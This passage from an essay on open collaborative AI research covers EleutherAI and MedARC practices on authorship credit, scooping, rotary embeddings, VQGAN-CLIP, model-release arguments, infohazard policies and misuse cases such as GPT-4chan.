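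In return, he is generous with authorship. Anyone whose code helps the project becomes an author, even if the code explored an idea that didn't make it into the paper or the person has since stopped taking part. Attending a few meetings is not enough. The order of names and a statement of who did what show how much each person contributed. Sophont, the company that supports MedARC, also considers the best volunteers for paid positions. Authorship and the chance of a job are both answers to the question of reward that Phang and colleagues left open, although the project can lose volunteers when Sophont hires them.

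Scotti's evidence, like EleutherAI's, comes from his own experience. He used these methods on MindEye, a project that uses brain scans to reconstruct the images people are looking at, and two MindEye papers were accepted at leading conferences. He doesn't say how many other projects used the methods and failed, or compare MindEye with a similar project run more loosely. The guide also advertises three new MedARC projects and invites readers to join. Much of the advice is plausible because it deals with problems that EleutherAI also reported, but nobody has tested whether trial tasks or weekly calls keep more volunteers.

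The closest thing to a test of how much shared computers matter came by accident, when Stability AI paused its support for MindEye. In the project's early phases, the company had given volunteers generous access to its cloud computers, and Scotti says the research went extremely well. After the pause, the volunteers had to go back to their own machines, and collaboration "slowed dramatically". He gives no figures, and other things may have changed at the same time, but the shared machines had let people without a powerful computer run experiments and had given everyone the same data and software. MedARC now gets its shared compute from Sophont, so the volunteers still depend on one company's support.

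## How to protect credit and decide what to keep private

MedARC's authorship rules set out how members of a project share credit, but they can't stop an outsider from publishing an idea posted in the channel. Phang and colleagues call this a significant concern for EleutherAI. Anyone can read a member's half-finished idea on the server and publish it without mentioning the group, and a company or a rich university lab can often run the experiments before the volunteers do.

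EleutherAI members have made modest efforts to protect credit by citing their own tweets to show when they first made a claim, and by blogging about findings they never wrote up formally. Phang and colleagues admit that this doesn't always work, and call the lost credit an "acceptable sacrifice" for the benefits of working in public. They don't give an example of an idea that somebody took or say how often it happened, so readers can't tell how much credit was lost. Newcomers hoping for a first publication probably had more to lose than Biderman and Gao, who already had well-known papers.

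### Rotary embeddings

The paper's only self-cited tweet is one from 2021 in which Biderman defends EleutherAI's enthusiasm for rotary embeddings. This is an odd example because Jianlin Su, not EleutherAI, invented them. He described them in a series of Chinese blog posts in early 2021 and then in a preprint with four colleagues.

Rotary embeddings let a language model keep track of word order. The model represents each word as a list of numbers and compares words by multiplying their lists together, which doesn't account for their positions in the text. Su's method takes the numbers in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow of a word at position m by m × θ, where θ is a fixed angle. The comparison between two words depends on the lengths of their arrows and the angle between them. For words at positions m and n, the turning changes that angle by (m − n)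 × θ, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the words.

On 20 April 2021, EleutherAI published *Rotary Embeddings*, an English explanation of Su's method. The post credits Su at the top and gives separate references for citing his method and citing the post. EleutherAI contributed a derivation in English, working code for four software packages, and tests. With models of about 1.4 billion parameters trained on the Pile, the loss was 2.173 with rotary embeddings, 2.223 with the method from Google's T5 and 2.240 with the method from GPT-3. The runs were short, at about 8 billion tokens, but smaller models trained on other text gave similar results. Rotary embeddings slowed models by only 1 to 3%.

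Later users of rotary embeddings therefore owed the idea to Su and, at most, some early evidence and publicity to EleutherAI. A dated tweet is a reasonable way to claim that limited credit. The more serious risk was that English-speaking readers would credit EleutherAI with Su's invention, and the post does a good job of preventing this. Su had also shared his work early, on a blog, and at least in this case the people who adopted it credited him.

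### VQGAN-CLIP and the cost of writing up late

EleutherAI's members kept the credit for VQGAN-CLIP even though they were slow to write it up. The system combines two existing models: VQGAN, which generates images, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The program starts from random noise, generates an image, scores it with CLIP, adjusts the generator's input to improve the score, and repeats this a few hundred times. Neither model needs further training, so people could run the system in a free online notebook.

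Katherine Crowson had the idea for VQGAN-CLIP and shared her notebook in spring 2021. *List of VQGAN+CLIP Implementations* (2021), a fan's collection from that August, identifies hers as the original and lists other people's reworked versions, some of them meant for non-programmers. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues did not describe the method in a paper, *VQGAN-CLIP*, until April 2022. By then, other researchers had adapted it to generate images from sound and to help design materials, and more than a dozen commercial apps offered it. The paper reports over 10 million uses across six of the commercial sites. EleutherAI later mentioned a billion on its blog, a hundred times as many, so that figure may have been a joke.

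Copying on this scale isn't scooping, since people knew whose notebook they were copying. Phang and colleagues count it as a benefit because many of the variants improved on the original. The authors also improved their own version by replacing Crowson's first way of searching for an image, which was too slow for interactive use. Daniel Kornis, who listed the company AIDock as his affiliation, added a step that made the pictures cleaner.

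Because of the delay, VQGAN-CLIP's developers had to compete with newer systems. In their tests, people rated how well each image matched its text, and VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 out of 5, against 3.3 for the best rival. But the developers used only twelve prompts, all their own, and compared VQGAN-CLIP with smaller public versions of OpenAI's systems because OpenAI had refused them access to the full ones. The comparison was also about to go out of date. EleutherAI recalls that three new text-to-image models appeared in a single week in early 2022, each clearly better than the one before.

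Another developer, Ryan Murdock, worked out a very similar technique at about the same time and tweeted about it, but didn't release it. Crowson and colleagues cite his tweets and say he declined their invitation to be a co-author. If either side had published sooner, the other might have felt scooped, although neither had copied anything. People used Crowson's version and named it as the original because it had a working notebook.

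### Did Google credit GPT-J?

Phang and colleagues worried most about industry labs, but at least one large company did credit an idea from EleutherAI. Each layer of a language model normally runs an attention block, which relates words to one another, and then a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. For GPT-J, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki ran the two blocks side by side and added the results. When a model is spread over many chips, the chips have to stop and combine their partial results after each block. Running the blocks in parallel reduces these exchanges from two per layer to one. Black and colleagues report that this made training 15% faster in the software behind GPT-J.

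Google used the same arrangement in PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Wang and Komatsuzaki. All ten authors worked at Google, and one of them, Aakanksha Chowdhery, was also the lead author on PaLM. They found that each step of text generation took 14% longer when they switched PaLM back to running the blocks in sequence. The later *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) also names Wang and Komatsuzaki as the first to use parallel layers.

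This is only one case, and credit was easy to give because Wang and Komatsuzaki had released a model and its code under their own names. Google could cite that release even without a journal or conference paper. A suggestion in a chat channel is much harder to cite, and other researchers may not know the real name of the person who made it. Crowson and colleagues thank the person who built their public demo by username, BoneAmputee.

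Public work can also make it unclear which institution deserves credit. Biderman once listed a paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, as an example of EleutherAI's research. Another researcher was surprised because he thought people at Apollo, a different organisation, had done most of the work and EleutherAI had only provided compute. Biderman replied that the project had moved into one of EleutherAI's channels after a member started a thread there, and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. Both descriptions could be fair. When people from several organisations work in the same public channel, the affiliations on the paper depend partly on what each author chooses to list.

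### Proving who was first

Scotti thinks theft is unlikely in practice. A project's code repository records when each change was made, so a volunteer can use the history as evidence against someone who copies the work, just as a preprint shows that a paper came first. Like Phang and colleagues, he offers no count of thefts. A dated record can settle who was first, but someone still has to notice the copying and persuade a journal, a conference or other researchers to care. The repository also does little to protect an idea that a member discussed before writing any code, although the chat log has dates too.

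MedARC still takes precautions. Scotti says the group plans to keep a few codebases private until the preprint comes out, but to give access to everyone who asks, so that it has a rough idea of who has looked at the code. Contributors sign an agreement about how the project may license their code. Volunteers who use the shared computers sign another, partly to discourage them from stealing code or scooping the group. Scotti also suggests making a public repository private for the last month or two before a preprint.

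That last precaution, closing the code near the end of a project, seems to offer the best tradeoff. By then the code works and the results are nearly ready, so a copycat would have the least left to do. It is also too late for most new volunteers to be useful, so the project loses little by shutting them out. Closing the code earlier would keep out the people MedARC hopes to recruit.

### What nobody can review in advance

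Scooping mostly hurts the people who chose to work in public, but dangerous information can hurt people who didn't make that choice. Some research is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful as well as useful ends. Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI thinks carefully before releasing a major model or dataset but can't examine every conversation as carefully, so it relies on community norms.

Members can spend weeks debating whether to release a finished model, because it stays private until somebody uploads it, but a chat message is public as soon as its author posts it. A moderator can delete the message, but by then an unknown number of people have read it and some may have copied it. The only effective check is the author's own judgement. A newcomer may not recognise a dangerous idea, and the habit of posting half-formed guesses adds to the risk.

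The paper doesn't explain what the norms are or describe anyone following them. Leahy has said elsewhere that EleutherAI delayed releasing some discoveries and never released others because of the risks, and that its members did an "astoundingly good job" of not promoting every finding. He also said that such an open community could contain information only to a limited extent. He didn't list the discoveries, so outsiders can't judge how well the norms worked. Not promoting a finding also protects less than keeping it secret if people can still search the conversation that led to it.

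### The case for releasing the models

EleutherAI's arguments about major releases are much more explicit. It published three of them in 2021 in *Why Release a Large Language Model*.

- Safety researchers need the weights of large models. GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size weren't "world-endingly dangerous" and that researchers should study them before more dangerous ones arrived.
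- OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by scaling up known methods. Several companies were already doing so. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them.
- Restricting access to language models wouldn't protect public debate, because propagandists already had cheap troll farms. The group compared the models to Photoshop, and said that society should study the attacks and develop defences.

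The second argument has some later support. One researcher estimated that OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-3's training code delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by only about two months, with a plausible range of one to six months. But the argument is strongest for organisations with money. Free weights make the most difference to people who could never have trained a model themselves, and EleutherAI had to assume that these people would do comparatively little harm.

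EleutherAI also said it would not release an unprecedentedly large model, such as one with one quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. Leahy later described a much stricter rule, under which the group wouldn't release any model that beat the best existing ones. A member made a similar argument in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *How harmful are improvements in AI poll*, saying EleutherAI's models were so far behind the leading ones that they contributed very little to progress towards more powerful AI.

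*Why Release a Large Language Model* can justify publishing GPT-NeoX-20B without justifying the habit of discussing every new idea in public. Its case for release depends on the important secret already being out and on a more powerful model already existing somewhere else, but a new idea on the server may be one that nobody else has had.

### Conjecture and other critics

Leahy partly came to share this worry. EleutherAI reports lightheartedly that when he left to found Conjecture, one attraction of running a company was that he could legally require employees not to share infohazards (information that is dangerous to spread). Conjecture reversed EleutherAI's rule by keeping work and models private unless the company decided to publish them. Leahy argued that nobody can take information back once it has spread, so researchers need time to think before they share it. He expected this to matter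 especially for alignment, because someone trying to make a model more controllable will almost certainly find ways to make it more capable too.

Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022. Leo Gao was among those who gave feedback on it, and less than three months later he co-authored the paper recommending science in the open. He could reasonably support both, since a safety company and a volunteer group may need different rules.

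Critics later accused Leahy of going from one extreme to the other without much explanation. He replied that EleutherAI had never believed in releasing everything, and *Why Release a Large Language Model* supports his claim. But he did change his approach to day-to-day work a great deal.

Others doubted that EleutherAI was doing much for safety. An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on risks from AI, recalled rejecting an application from Leahy because EleutherAI "mostly seemed like capabilities-research", meaning work that makes AI more powerful. The fund said it would be interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. Biderman later reported that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, had recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for the institute's interpretability research. The recommendation shows that a funder concerned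 about AI risk valued the group's later work, but it doesn't contradict the Long-Term Future Fund's objection to the earlier mix of capabilities and safety work.

Nora Belrose, who had revived the Tuned Lens, defended openness in EleutherAI's year-two retrospective. She wrote that too many people in alignment think open models and open publication are bad for the world, either because they speed up AI or because they help the wrong people. She disagreed "pretty strongly" and called EleutherAI by far the most transparent organisation working on alignment and interpretability. Her short statement doesn't answer either worry directly, but she does name a concrete benefit, saying she couldn't have done her research without the group's compute and volunteers.

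One interviewer, who had spent three hours talking to Leahy, tried to quantify the dispute, using the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper as one unit. The total for EleutherAI ranged from one unit of harm to a little over three units of good. The inputs are guesses, and the interviewer admitted that adding up the ends of separate ranges isn't how probability works. Most of the harm came from the Pile and from models that the group might release in future. Nearly all the good came from researchers becoming interested in alignment, members changing careers to work on it, and having a place where both kinds of researcher could talk. On these guesses, the open community did more good than the open models. But the interviewer left out any harm from ideas that spread through the chat, a risk that Phang and colleagues said they couldn't control.

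### What people did with the releases

The best-known misuse of an EleutherAI model came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from a section of 4chan notorious for hate speech. He then let the model, GPT-4chan, post there without telling users that it was a bot. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which restricted and then disabled access to it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning his actions.

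GPT-4chan is a problem of open products, because Kilcher needed GPT-J's weights and could have used them just as easily if EleutherAI had developed the model in secret. The case also shows a weakness in the argument that determined actors would get the technology anyway, since an individual YouTuber probably couldn't have trained GPT-J from scratch. Hugging Face could take down his version, but nobody could recall the copies of GPT-J that people had already downloaded.

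The copyright dispute over the Pile also concerns a product, the dataset itself, and wasn't caused by open chat. About an eighth of the Pile was Books3, a collection of books from a piracy site. In July 2023 Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got Books3 taken offline with copyright notices, but copies kept circulating. The next year, three authors sued Anthropic for training AI on pirated books. EleutherAI's openness about what was in the Pile may have made it an easier target, since authors can't easily object to a dataset whose contents a company keeps secret.

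In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners, including Hugging Face and the Library of Congress, released the Common Pile, a dataset containing only text whose licences allow its use for training language models. More than two dozen researchers at 14 institutions worked on it, and people had to check the material by hand. The models they trained on it performed about as well as Llama 2, a Meta model from two years earlier. Licensed text can therefore produce a useful model, but it takes much more labour, and so far the results are weaker than those of the best models of the day.

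EleutherAI now also works on safeguards that keep working after someone retrains an open-weight model or alters its internals. Effective safeguards would make another GPT-4chan harder to build while still letting the institute release its weights. They wouldn't affect what people post on the Discord server.
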